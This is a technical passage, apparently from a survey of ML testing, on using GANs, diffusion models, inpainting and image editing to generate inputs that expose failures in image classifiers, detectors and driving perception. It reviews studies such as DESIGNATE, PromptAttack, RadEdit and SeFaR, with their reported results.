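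StyleGAN2, the GAN they use, has three vectors to which such changes can be made. It first converts the random vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$, then converts $w$ into a longer style vector $s$. The image starts as a fixed 4-by-4 block and grows layer by layer, and the numbers in $s$ scale the filters of each layer. In a face generator, styles in the early, coarse layers affect pose and hairstyle, and those in the late layers affect fine texture. The version that produces 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images has 512 numbers in $z$, 512 in $w$ and 9,088 in $s$.

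The style vector suits testing because each of its numbers tends to control a separate visual attribute. Le Coz and colleagues also found that correctly classified and misclassified digits were easier to tell apart by their style vectors than by $z$ or $w$, even though the generator was trained without the classifier.

### Following the classifier's gradient

If testers have the weights of both networks, they can calculate which style numbers matter. Le Coz and colleagues generate an image $x = G(s)$ and take the classifier's score $C_y(x)$ for the true class $y$. They then differentiate that score with respect to each style dimension $s_j$ and average over $N$ generated images:

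$$g_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, C_{y_n}\big(G(s^{(n)})\big)}{\partial s_j}.$$

The calculation runs backwards through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to the style vector, and gives the derivatives for all dimensions in one pass. Changing dimension $j$ strongly affects the score when the derivative $g_j$ is large in absolute value, so the program ranks the dimensions by $|g_j|$. The sign of $g_j$ shows which direction lowers the score.

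Averaging keeps one odd image from deciding the ranking, but it can also hide a dimension that affects classification. If thicker strokes make half the digits harder to classify and the other half easier, the effects cancel. Le Coz and colleagues also calculate the averages separately for each digit class, which should reduce this problem.

Next, they take the average style vector of a class, which produces a typical 3 or 7, and shift one high-ranking dimension until the true-class score falls to 0.50. The scores of the ten classes add up to 1, so no other class can score higher while the true class is above 0.50. The resulting image is a corner case, made with roughly the smallest change along this dimension that can cause a misclassification.

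The method was tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Half the images were left clean, and the rest had blur and noise added at three levels of severity. A simple network trained on this mixture classified 97% of the test images correctly.

To check the generator, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained network called Inception turns every image into a vector of features, and the distance compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets:

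$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Two sets of images with identical feature means and covariances have an FID of 0. Le Coz and colleagues measured a very low FID of 1.63 between 50,000 generated images and the 60,000 training images. But FID compares whole sets, and a search deliberately selects unusual images, so a low FID doesn't show that the images it returns are plausible digits.

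Of the ten most influential dimensions, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. The corner cases also differed by class. A 4 reached 0.50 through noise or a distorted structure, while a 3 reached it by turning into an 8, a 1 or a 5. Some of those altered 3s may not be failures, because the correct label may have changed too.

Le Coz and colleagues also measured how accuracy fell as style vectors moved away from the centre of the correctly classified images. As expected, it fell faster for a classifier trained only on clean digits. 3s and 9s were harder to classify than 0s and 7s. These measurements could help a developer choose between two classifiers with similar test scores.

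MNIST is an easy test because its digits are small and centred on a blank background. The researchers had also added the noise themselves, so the three noise directions partly recover what they put in. The deformed and partly hidden digits are more interesting because nobody had added those. The experiment used only generated images. To start from a real photograph, testers would first have to find a style vector that reproduces it, and any details lost in that step could affect the result for a street scene.

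In their paper on uncertainty, Le Coz and colleagues replaced the search with a generator that takes the classifier's confidence as an extra input. After training, a tester can request images of a 3 with confidence 0.7, or hold the random vector fixed and lower the confidence to see how the image changes. The harder images had odder shapes, more noise and more blur. However, the classifier's confidence in an image often differed considerably from the requested value, especially when that value was 0.7. Low confidence is also not a reliable sign of failure, because a classifier can be confidently wrong, and some digits are ambiguous to people as well.

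Both experiments were part of Adrien Le Coz's doctoral research at Université Paris-Saclay. The thesis, *Characterization of a Reliability Domain for Image Classifiers*, combines three ways to establish when people can trust a classifier. Generated extreme examples illustrate the classifier's limits. Statistical methods let it abstain when uncertain and make its confidence match its accuracy more closely. Models that handle both images and text describe which images are likely to cause errors. The latent search provides only the examples, not a failure rate or a description of the images likely to cause errors.

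### A genetic search that needs only scores

Testers often don't have a component's weights, for example when a supplier keeps them secret. Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that needs only the classifier's output scores. It gives each image $x$ a fitness,

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x),$$

which is the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class. Lower values are closer to a misclassification, and a negative value means that the classifier has chosen another class. The search runs as follows.

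1. Start from a seed, a latent vector whose image the classifier gets right, and make 25 slightly altered copies.
2. Generate an image from each copy and calculate its fitness. If the lowest fitness is negative, return that image and stop.
3. Otherwise keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness.
4. Make 15 new vectors to replace the rest. *Crossover* joins the first part of one surviving vector to the last part of another, cutting both at the same random point. *Mutation* adds random noise, $z' = z + \delta\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution and $\delta$ is the step size. *Clamping* moves any number outside the range seen during the generator's training back to the nearest limit.
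5. Repeat for up to 250 rounds. If the best fitness has not changed since the last round, double $\delta$ to help the search escape; otherwise reset it to its starting value.

Here is one round with made-up numbers, three vectors instead of 25, and a much larger step than the real experiments used. The seed is $(0.2, -1.0, 0.6, 2.8)$, and the classifier gives its image 0.90 for the correct class, 9, and 0.07 for 4, so its fitness is 0.83. The altered copies have these scores:

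| Vector | Score for 9 | Score for 4 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $= (0.2, -1.1, 0.7, 2.9)$ | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| B $= (0.3, -0.9, 0.4, 2.7)$ | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C $= (0.1, -1.0, 0.6, 2.8)$ | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The program keeps A and B and drops C. The best fitness has improved from 0.83 to 0.45, so $\delta$ stays at its starting value of 0.2. Crossover joins the first two numbers of A to the last two of B, giving $(0.2, -1.1, 0.4, 2.7)$. If the random noise is $(0.5, -1.0, 1.5, 2.0)$, mutation produces $(0.3, -1.3, 0.7, 3.1)$. Clamping to the training range of −3 to 3 changes the last number to 3.0. If the classifier gives the new image 0.42 for 9 and 0.51 for 4, its fitness is −0.09, and the search returns it.

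The fitness function doesn't measure whether the image still shows a 9, and the people Maryam and colleagues asked often disagreed with the assumed label. Clamping helps only a little, because every number in a vector can be within its usual range while the combination is still unusual.

### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

StyleGAN users have a stronger way to keep images plausible, called truncation. It moves a vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

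$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}).$$

At $\psi = 1$ the images are unchanged, and as $\psi$ falls they become more typical and less varied. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) tested whether lowering $\psi$ helps to find failures.

Merabishvili and colleagues built on Mimicry, a tool from *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024). Mimicry finds the class with the second-highest score, generates examples of it and mixes their styles into the original image. For example, if 4 has the second-highest score for an image of a 9, the tool gives the 9 some features of a 4. Merabishvili and colleagues repeatedly halved the range of possible mixing weights to find the smallest one that changed the prediction. They compared this with a simpler "first-flip" search, which only lowers $\psi$ in steps until the prediction changes.

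They also tried an adaptive version of style mixing, which lowers $\psi$ for each seed only as far as needed to get a usable image. The experiments covered MNIST, the clothing images of Fashion MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For each setting, they collected 25 images that changed the prediction, and two people judged whether each image was a valid example of its class.

| Data set | Method | Seeds used | Valid images out of 25 |
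|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Style mixing, no truncation | 504 | 11 |
| | Style mixing, $\psi = 0.6$ | 455 | 20 |
| | Style mixing, adaptive | 161 | 15 |
| | First-flip | 499 | 19 |
| Fashion MNIST | Style mixing, no truncation | 431 | 23 |
| | Style mixing, $\psi = 0.6$ | 392 | 24 |
| | Style mixing, adaptive | 169 | 22 |
| | First-flip | 93 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Style mixing, no truncation | 275 | 13 |
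| | Style mixing, $\psi = 0.6$ | 158 | 17 |
| | Style mixing, adaptive | 255 | 13 |
| | First-flip | 266 | 16 |

Moderate truncation clearly helped on MNIST. It made little difference on Fashion MNIST, where nearly all the images were already valid, and the gain on CIFAR-10 is small enough to be due to chance. The adaptive version needed far fewer seeds on MNIST and Fashion MNIST but only slightly fewer on CIFAR-10. With only 25 images per setting, these results support using some truncation but not any particular value of $\psi$.

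Truncation also reduced variety. On MNIST, the average perceptual difference between valid images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at $\psi = 0.6$, though the adaptive version reached 0.252. Lower variety is a drawback in safety testing because pulling every vector towards the average steers the search away from rare conditions. The first-flip results show that typical images can cause failures too. One image that people could not accept as its class became acceptable at $\psi = 0.55$, but the classifier, which had been giving the expected answer, then got it wrong.

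### Searching a simulator and rendering with a GAN

The methods above assume that the image keeps its label while the latent vector changes. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) instead uses a simulator to get the correct labels. Its tool, DESIGNATE, searches over the position and orientation of a simulated car. For each setting, the simulator produces a map that labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. A GAN trained on Cityscapes, a collection of European street photographs, turns the map into a realistic image, and the map provides the correct labels for that image.

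The component under test is a segmentation network, which also labels every pixel. Attaoui and colleagues score its performance on cars by intersection over union (IoU),

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the car pixels it labels correctly, $FP$ the pixels it wrongly labels as car and $FN$ the car pixels it misses. A perfect result is 1. A genetic algorithm looks for images with a low IoU that also differ from those already found, and runs for 100 generations of 12 images. A second study used a simulator of Martian terrain and averaged the IoU over all classes, such as sand and bedrock.

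| Images (median IoU) | Road scenes | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Real test images | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Generated from random settings | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Found by DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Found by the same search without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Real test images, after retraining on DESIGNATE's images | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The search found harder road scenes than random settings did, and the network labeled no car pixels correctly in at least a quarter of them. The search also found harder Mars images than random sampling did, but the network did slightly worse still on real photographs. The generated Martian scenes were evidently too easy, and the search made them roughly as hard as the real photographs. The very low score without the GAN is less impressive than it looks, because Attaoui and colleagues attribute it to the Mars simulator's unrealistic images.

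DESIGNATE was also compared with TACTIC, a tool that does search a latent space. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs and adjusts the latent vector to make the network perform as badly as possible. The network's median IoU on TACTIC's rain and daytime-snow images was only 0.10, but these images contained no visible cars for it to find. On road scenes from another tool, DeepJanus, the median was 0.74, slightly lower than for DESIGNATE, but most of them showed distant cars only a few pixels wide. Ranking by lowest IoU would have favoured both kinds of useless image.

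DESIGNATE can have the same problem if its GAN leaves out a car that is on the map. For road scenes, it therefore discards an image if the network's IoU is more than 0.1 lower on the realistic version than on the simulator's own picture. This removes many bad renderings but could also hide real weaknesses that appear only in realistic images. DESIGNATE also rejects road scenes where cars fill 40% or more of the picture, on the grounds that other sensors would normally keep the car from getting so close.

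Retraining gives better evidence that the images are useful, because Attaoui and colleagues measured its effect on real photographs. Adding up to 900 of DESIGNATE's images to the training data raised the median IoU from 0.82 to 0.90 on roads and from 0.44 to 0.53 on Mars. Training for longer on the original data raised it to 0.84 and 0.47. However, the road search varies only the car's position and direction, so it can't reveal a weakness in fog or at night.

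### Choosing access, step size and generator

A gradient gives the most information per image, but computing it requires the classifier's weights. The genetic search needs only scores and makes up for the missing gradient by trying many more images. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that needs only the predicted class of the original image and of each altered one. LATTE encodes a real image, moves its latent vector one step towards that of an "anchor" image from another class, and decodes the result. It repeats this with many anchors to explore several directions around the original image.

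LATTE's decoder accepts only combinations of entries from a learned codebook, so LATTE replaces each part of the moved vector with the nearest entry. This helps keep the image plausible. On five data sets and ten classifiers, LATTE found more changed predictions than three earlier latent-space tools with the same budget. Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not as proof of an error.

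All these methods involve a similar compromise in choosing the step size. Small steps give near copies of the seed that are rarely misclassified, but large steps may leave the region where the generator produces sensible images. Maryam and colleagues set their starting steps at one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the range of latent values. Most GAN searches on MNIST ran out of rounds with the smaller step, while nearly all succeeded with the larger one. They found no clear evidence that larger steps produced fewer valid images, though both steps are small and the generators' class labels or prompts may have helped keep the images valid.

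The time required depends on both preparing the generator and running it. A full search has 250 rounds of 25 images each, or 6,250 images. For MNIST, Maryam and colleagues trained a GAN in nine minutes, and at 0.7 milliseconds per image, generating the images for a full search takes about four seconds. They also adapted Stable Diffusion using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. That training took almost seven hours, and at nearly a second per image, generating the images for a full search would take about 100 minutes.

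For the larger photographs of ImageNet, training a GAN on the whole data set took 15 days, whereas adapting Stable Diffusion to a single class, such as teddy bears, took half an hour. But Stable Diffusion then took about two seconds to generate each image, nearly a hundred times as long as the GAN. A team that needs a few hundred searches on one class will save time by adapting an existing model, but a team that tests every new version of a component on many classes may do better to train its own. An existing model may also cover rare conditions missing from the component's training data, though testers know less about what it has learned.

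Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, use gradients to steer an existing diffusion model towards images that make a component fail. Their tool, HyNeA, freezes the diffusion model and attaches an extra network that initially has no effect. It generates an image from random noise, measures how close the component is to the desired failure, and passes the gradient back through every denoising step to adjust the extra network. It repeats this until the component fails, then starts over for the next test. The method needs no examples of failures, but it uses a lot of memory because the gradient depends on every denoising step.

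HyNeA also works on object detectors, which can propose thousands of boxes for one image. Averaging over all of them would leave each box with almost no influence on the gradient, so HyNeA uses only the five most confident detections. This could matter for a pedestrian detector, since a half-hidden person may never be among those five. Weissl and colleagues report 20–100% more relevant failures than earlier generative methods in about the same running time.

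## Testing vision components with images made from text descriptions

A text search starts from a written description, such as a blue dog seen from behind in foggy mountains at night, and uses a text-to-image model to produce pictures of it. This avoids having to describe the failing images afterwards, as a latent search requires. However, a text search can test only the conditions that somebody has listed, so it complements latent search rather than replacing it.

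### One round of the test

The dog-classifier study by Le Coz and colleagues shows how the search works. Each round has six steps.

1. Choose one value for every attribute, for example white, side view, beach, day and rain.
2. Insert the values into a sentence template to make a prompt.
3. Generate images from the prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1.
4. Discard images that don't match the prompt, and continue until 50 remain.
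5. Run the classifier on the 50 images and record its accuracy.
6. Use the results so far to choose the next combination.

Le Coz and colleagues built the classifier from a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, including 119 breeds of dog. They added up the scores of those 119 classes to get one score for "dog". The resulting classifier was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation images. They then defined four kinds of weather, seven locations, two times of day, eight colours and three viewpoints, which give $4 \times 7 \times 2 \times 8 \times 3 = 1{,}344$ combinations. Removing the impossible ones left 1,032.

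For the filter in step 4, CLIP turns images and texts into vectors that lie close together when they match. For an image $x$ made from prompt $t_i$, the program compares the image with all 1,032 prompts and keeps it only if

$$i = \arg\max_k \;\cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\, E_{\text{text}}(t_k)\big),$$

where $E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are CLIP's two encoders. This is a strict rule. A good picture of a white dog on a rainy beach fails if CLIP finds it slightly closer to the prompt for a beige dog. For some combinations, the generator had to make hundreds of images before 50 passed. Testing one combination took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor, and testing all 1,032 took about 200 hours.

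The classifier's accuracy on images of a white dog seen from the side on a beach by day was 98% in sunshine, 94% in snow and 86% in rain. Its accuracy on images of the blue dog in the foggy mountains was only 66%. The larger differences are convincing, but the difference between 94% and 86% is only four images out of 50, which could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing which combinations to test

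This study built on an earlier paper, *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, by Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues at Bosch. Their method, PromptAttack, starts from an ODD and looks for combinations of attributes that are rare in ordinary data and often misclassified. It chooses the combinations in advance by three-way combinatorial testing, which guarantees that for any three attributes, every possible trio of values appears in at least one test. For images of minivans, this reduced the number of combinations from 18,720 to 1,230.

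A fixed list of tests doesn't change in response to the results. If the first 20 tests show that the classifier often misclassifies blue dogs, the next 20 are no more likely to include one. Le Coz and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimization to choose each combination after the first ten, which were random. This method searches for the lowest or highest values of a function that takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate. The program fits a predictive model that needs little computation to the results so far, uses it to pick the next test, adds the new result and fits the model again.

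Their predictive model was Lasso, a form of linear regression. It estimates the accuracy on a combination $s$ as

$$\hat{a}(s) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j(s_j),$$

where $b$ is a baseline and $w_j(s_j)$ is the effect of the value chosen for attribute $j$. There are only $4+7+2+8+3 = 24$ such effects to estimate. Lasso also penalises large effects and sets many of them to zero, which keeps the estimates sensible when there are few results. To take made-up numbers, suppose the baseline is 0.95, rain lowers accuracy by 0.10, night by 0.05 and blue fur by 0.15. The model then predicts 0.65 for a blue dog in the rain at night, even if the program has never tested those three together.

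A common rule for picking the next test is expected improvement,

$$\text{EI}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; a_{\min} - a(s))\big],$$

where $a_{\min}$ is the lowest accuracy found so far and the average is over the model's uncertainty about $a(s)$. A combination scores well if the model predicts low accuracy or is very unsure about it. Le Coz and colleagues used a rule inspired by this one. Since Lasso gives a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, their rule seems to amount to testing whichever combination has the lowest predicted accuracy.

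They had already measured all 1,032 combinations, so they could replay different searches and compare how quickly each found the worst tenth (103 combinations). Bayesian optimization found all 103 after about 300 evaluations according to the caption of the results chart, but after about 40% of the combinations (roughly 413) according to the text. That would take 60 to 83 hours, compared with 200 hours to test every combination. A random search would have to test nearly every combination to find all 103. A genetic algorithm did much better than random search but worse than Bayesian optimization, and combinatorial testing was barely better than random search.

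The comparison with combinatorial testing appears to contain a mistake. Le Coz and colleagues report that three-way testing selected 61 combinations, but it would need at least 172. Their 1,032 combinations include at least that many different trios of colour, location and weather, and each test covers only one trio. The reported number fits pairwise testing, which needs at least $8 \times 7 = 56$ tests to cover every pairing of colour and location. With the same number of tests, both the genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimization found many more low-accuracy combinations than combinatorial testing did, so the general result probably stands.

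### Errors that need several attributes at once

The Lasso model adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent a failure that appears only when several attributes coincide. Metzen and colleagues found such a failure when they generated 16 images for each of their 1,230 minivan combinations and tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet. For the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", VGG16 labelled 25% of the images as snowplows. ViT-B/16 handled changes to one attribute at a time, but labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows when all the changes were combined.

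Their explanation is plausible because snowplows are often orange and often photographed in snow, and a rear view hides the plow that would distinguish them from minivans. A newer classifier, ConvNeXt-B, mistook only 1% of the same images for snowplows, which is good evidence that the pictures did show minivans. Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photographs that matched the description. ConvNeXt-B mistook six of them for snowplows, and the other classifiers mistook up to eight. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, but it suggests that generated images can understate a weakness as well as exaggerate it.

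Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete search may miss a combination that is difficult for unusual reasons. Three-way testing is slower at finding the worst conditions, but it will include orange, snow and a rear view together at least once. A tester could reasonably run a three-way set first, then give the results to a model that accounts for interactions between attributes.

PromptAttack ranks each combination by the median score over its 16 images. This limits the influence of a few bad images, but a failure affecting a quarter of the images may also hardly change the median. To check the ranking, Metzen and colleagues built classifiers with planted weaknesses. Each classifier tended to mistake one particular kind of car for a truck. With 16 images for each of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type, the method ranked the planted weakness at or near the top.

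They also measured how much naming the combination in the prompt improved coverage. Among 40,000 images generated from the prompt "An image of a car", some of the 100 combinations almost never appeared. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the images, compared with an ideal of 1%.

### What the generator adds or leaves out

A text-to-image model also adds things that the prompt doesn't mention. In the dog study, Stable Diffusion tended to add umbrellas to rain scenes and sunglasses to beach scenes. If the classifier does worse on rain scenes, the cause may be an umbrella covering part of the dog rather than the rain. The CLIP filter does little to remove such images, because a picture with an umbrella still matches a prompt about rain.

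Some prompts changed the style of the image. Nearly all the images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, but replacing rain with snow fixed this. The viewpoint was also sometimes wrong, even after filtering. Le Coz and colleagues suggest adding words such as "a realistic image" to the prompt, so somebody has to look at samples from each part of the search and revise the wording.

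*FineGRAIN* (2025) lists 27 specific ways in which text-to-image models fail to follow a prompt, and tests five models on 25 to 30 manually written prompts for each failure type. A survey, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), describes a study in which diffusion models sometimes ignored the requested colour of a person's clothing. That error would invalidate a test of whether a detector misses people in reflective or dark clothes. The survey also reports that images become less realistic as prompts become more unusual, probably because the training data contain few real photographs of unusual conditions, which are the ones testers most want to test.

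A generator that makes better-looking images is not necessarily better for testing. In the experiment with planted weaknesses, Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than versions 2.0 and 2.1, apparently because it followed prompts more faithfully. The method still worked when Metzen and colleagues cut the denoising to five steps, which made the images visibly worse. They had to give the word "minivan" extra weight in the prompt to make minivans appear reliably. Nobody can inspect thousands of images by hand, as ICCV Daily (2023) points out in its account of the work, so an image that doesn't match its prompt can easily be counted as a classifier failure.

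Some conditions are also hard to describe in words. A tester can prompt for a pedestrian behind a van, but cannot easily specify which half of the body is hidden or where in the picture the person stands.

### Repainting part of a real street scene

Testers can avoid some of these problems by starting with a photograph and using the generator to replace only part of it, which is called inpainting. A mask marks the area to replace, and the generator fills it in to fit the prompt and the surrounding photograph.

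Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, kept a vehicle and repainted everything around it. A segmentation model traced the outline of a car, truck or drone, and the rest of the picture became the mask. The prompts asked for fog, glare, snow, dust storms and similar conditions. To make failures more likely, the program also adjusted the generator's noise $\varepsilon$ at each denoising step in the direction that increased the detector's error $\mathcal{L}$:

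$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t}\, \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \varepsilon},$$

where $z_t$ is the partly denoised image in latent form and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method thus combines a text prompt with the kind of gradient that latent searches use, and it requires access to the detector's weights.

The detector missed the vehicle, gave it the wrong class or reported an object that wasn't there in 6.58% of the generated images. This is a low rate for a method designed to find failures. Zarei and colleagues give no failure rate for images made without the gradient, so it is unclear how much the gradient helped. They also don't state the total number of images, but one of their comparisons used 76 generated car images, and five failures in 76 would give 6.58%. Missed vehicles were common in low-contrast images with fog or rain. Some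 images also contained uneven road markings or strange objects, which could themselves have caused errors.

GPT-4o was asked to explain each result from a map of the image areas that had influenced the detector. It described the images well but was poor at judging whether the detector had made an error. For car images without a failure, only 17% of its judgements correctly reported no error.

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) kept the street in each image and used inpainting to add new objects to it. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a text prompt names, such as "object on the street", rather than a fixed list of classes. To get a wide variety of objects, the researchers combined up to four random dictionary words in each inpainting prompt. They then removed the failed edits by hand,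 including some where the model had painted no object.

With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO, the best detector overall, missed 14% of the real objects in 179 photographs and 16% of the painted ones in 3,539 edited versions. With "object on the street", it missed 9% of the real objects and 26% of the painted ones. A tester would therefore have to settle on one prompt for the results to be meaningful. Some of the misses may also be scoring errors, because a detection counted only if its box sufficiently overlapped the area marked for painting, and a painted object does not always fill that area.

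The most useful finding was that misses clustered by position. The same scenes kept producing misses whatever object was painted into them, so Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 versions of each of several scenes, with objects at random places on the road. Grounding DINO overlooked nearly everything in some parts of a scene and almost nothing in others. The clusters remained when every object was a robot, which suggests that position mattered more than the kind of object. Their locations varied with the scene, detector and prompt, so no simple rule such as "lower right corner" could describe them. A search over whole-image prompts would probably not have found this pattern, because the prompts could not control position.

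### Changing one attribute of a real image

Two images made from different prompts differ in many ways besides the attribute the tester changed. For example, adding rain to a prompt for a dog on a beach also changes the dog's pose and the shape of the beach, so testers have to average over many images to see the effect of rain. Editing an existing image instead produces a matched pair, as in metamorphic testing, and the original's labels usually still apply. However, editing can only start from recorded scenes, and an edit may change more than it should.

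*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) deals with such side effects in chest X-rays. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the image. A detector trained on such images may learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. To check for this, testers need images with a drain but no pneumothorax, and the real test set had only 16.

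A prompt alone cannot reliably produce them. The generator learned from images in which drains and pneumothoraces occur together, so when the researchers asked an earlier editing method to remove the pneumothorax, it removed the drain too. RadEdit therefore takes two masks: an edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$ over the area to change, and a keep mask $m_{\text{keep}}$ over anything that must stay. At each denoising step, the prompt $p$ has an effect only inside the edit mask:

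$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon(z) + w\, m_{\text{edit}}\,\big(\varepsilon(z, p) - \varepsilon(z)\big).$$

This is the usual guidance formula with the mask added and a high guidance scale, $w = 15$. The program then restores the original content inside the keep mask. The rest of the image may change slightly without following the prompt, which avoids a visible seam around the edit. Finally, a model trained on X-rays and radiology reports checks whether the image changed in the same direction as the text, and the program discards poor matches.

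This produced 628 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. In a second experiment, Pérez-García and colleagues removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 images. The detector in that experiment had learned from positive cases from some hospitals and negative cases from others, so it could have been recognising each hospital's markings.

| Detector | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
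|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, trained on cases from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, trained on cases from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, trained on the biased data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to locate the disease and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The better-trained detectors serve as a control. If flaws in the edited images had caused the failures, those detectors should have failed too, but they mostly didn't. The two columns are not quite comparable because the edited sets contain only patients without the disease, so a detector that always answered "no" would score 100% on them. Still, the first detector's fall to 5.5% leaves little doubt that it had learned the wrong thing.

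RadEdit tests only for failures that people already suspect. Someone must guess that the drain is the problem and supply masks for both the drain and the disease. RadEdit also cannot make edits that would change the correct answer elsewhere in the image. For example, enlarging the heart would alter the outline of the lungs, so the existing labels for a program that traces the lungs would be wrong. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) warns that an edit can increase the intended sign of disease but also change related findings, and that a score for the intended sign alone may reward such an edit.

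*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu et al., 2025) automates the choice of edits. One model captions an existing photograph, and a language model picks words that could change without affecting the correct answer, then rewrites the caption. A diffusion model generates a new picture from the new caption, following the edges in the original photograph, which keeps the layout but repaints everything. The classifier ResNet18 misclassified 53% of these images.

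People judged that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images still showed the original class, but only 82.7% of the images that ResNet18 had misclassified did. These figures are hard to reconcile. If ResNet18 misclassified 53% of all the images and 17% of those no longer showed their class, about 9% of the random sample should have been faulty, not 0.3%. The study used two types of question, which may explain the gap. The lower figure is the relevant one for counting failures. In street scenes, only 11 of the 13 pictures on which the judges agreed still showed the pedestrians, so some of the pedestrians that a network appeared to miss may not have been there.

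More recent editing models let testers change one feature without altering the rest of the scene. Some testers now start from a written requirement. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) turns the condition in a requirement into a prompt and uses the required behaviour as the pass criterion. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) edits images on which the component already behaves correctly. One of its requirements is that a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. The colour of that vehicle should make no difference, so *SeFaR* changes it and checks whether the driving network now accelerates.

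The edits begin with broad features, such as the colour or type of the vehicle. A vision-language model then compares each failing image with its original and identifies what changed, and the next round concentrates on those details. The search found that teal vehicles caused failures, although teal was not among the initial edits. Changing the vehicle to green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, compared with 11.3% for blue and 10.5% for a truck.

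Combining changes again had unpredictable effects. A green truck caused failures in 25.5% of tests, fewer than green alone, so adding the separate effects would have given the wrong failure rate. Adding them would have been about right for a requirement not to steer left out of the leftmost lane, where changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing the traffic-light poles in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%.

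Automatic checks found that 93.4% of the edited images still met the condition in the requirement, and 16.3% of tests revealed a failure. Replacing the whole background produced far more failures, about 90% for the steering requirement. That result is uncertain because the driving network was trained only on simulator images and may have failed simply because the new backgrounds looked different.

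Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tested whether edited images can predict how classifiers perform on real ones. Their generator, a type of VAE, encodes a chest X-ray, replaces a recorded attribute such as the scanner's make or the patient's sex, and decodes the image. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers on images from one make of scanner, then measured how much accuracy changed on edited images and on real images from the other make. The two changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of five standard filters, such as blur and contrast. The correlation was 0.85 for changes of sex and 0.69 for mammograms from different scanners, with edited images underestimating the drop in accuracy.

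These correlations pool results that are not fully independent, so they are probably less precise than they look. The generator was also trained on images from the target scanners, though those images did not need pneumonia labels. A hospital could therefore use this method before it had labelled images from a new scanner, but only once some images from that scanner were available.

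## Generating sequences of events that make a driving or flying system fail

The generated images discussed so far test a component one picture at a time. In use, a perception error causes harm only through how the rest of the system responds. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, measures the distance to an obstacle 20 times a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs about 14 metres to stop. One wrong reading delays braking by a twentieth of a second, or 75 centimetres of travel. If every reading is five metres too long, the car brakes five metres too late and, without a safety margin, hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

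To search for such failures, a tester generates a whole sequence of errors or events, runs the system on it in a simulator and scores the run. Engineers call the usual score robustness. For two vehicles, it is the smallest separation they reach during the run,

$$\rho = \min_t d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between them at time step $t$. A robustness of 0 means a collision, and a small positive value means a near miss. The search can therefore tell which runs came close to failing. Errors that never change how the car drives leave the score unchanged.

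### Sampling sensor errors that end in a collision

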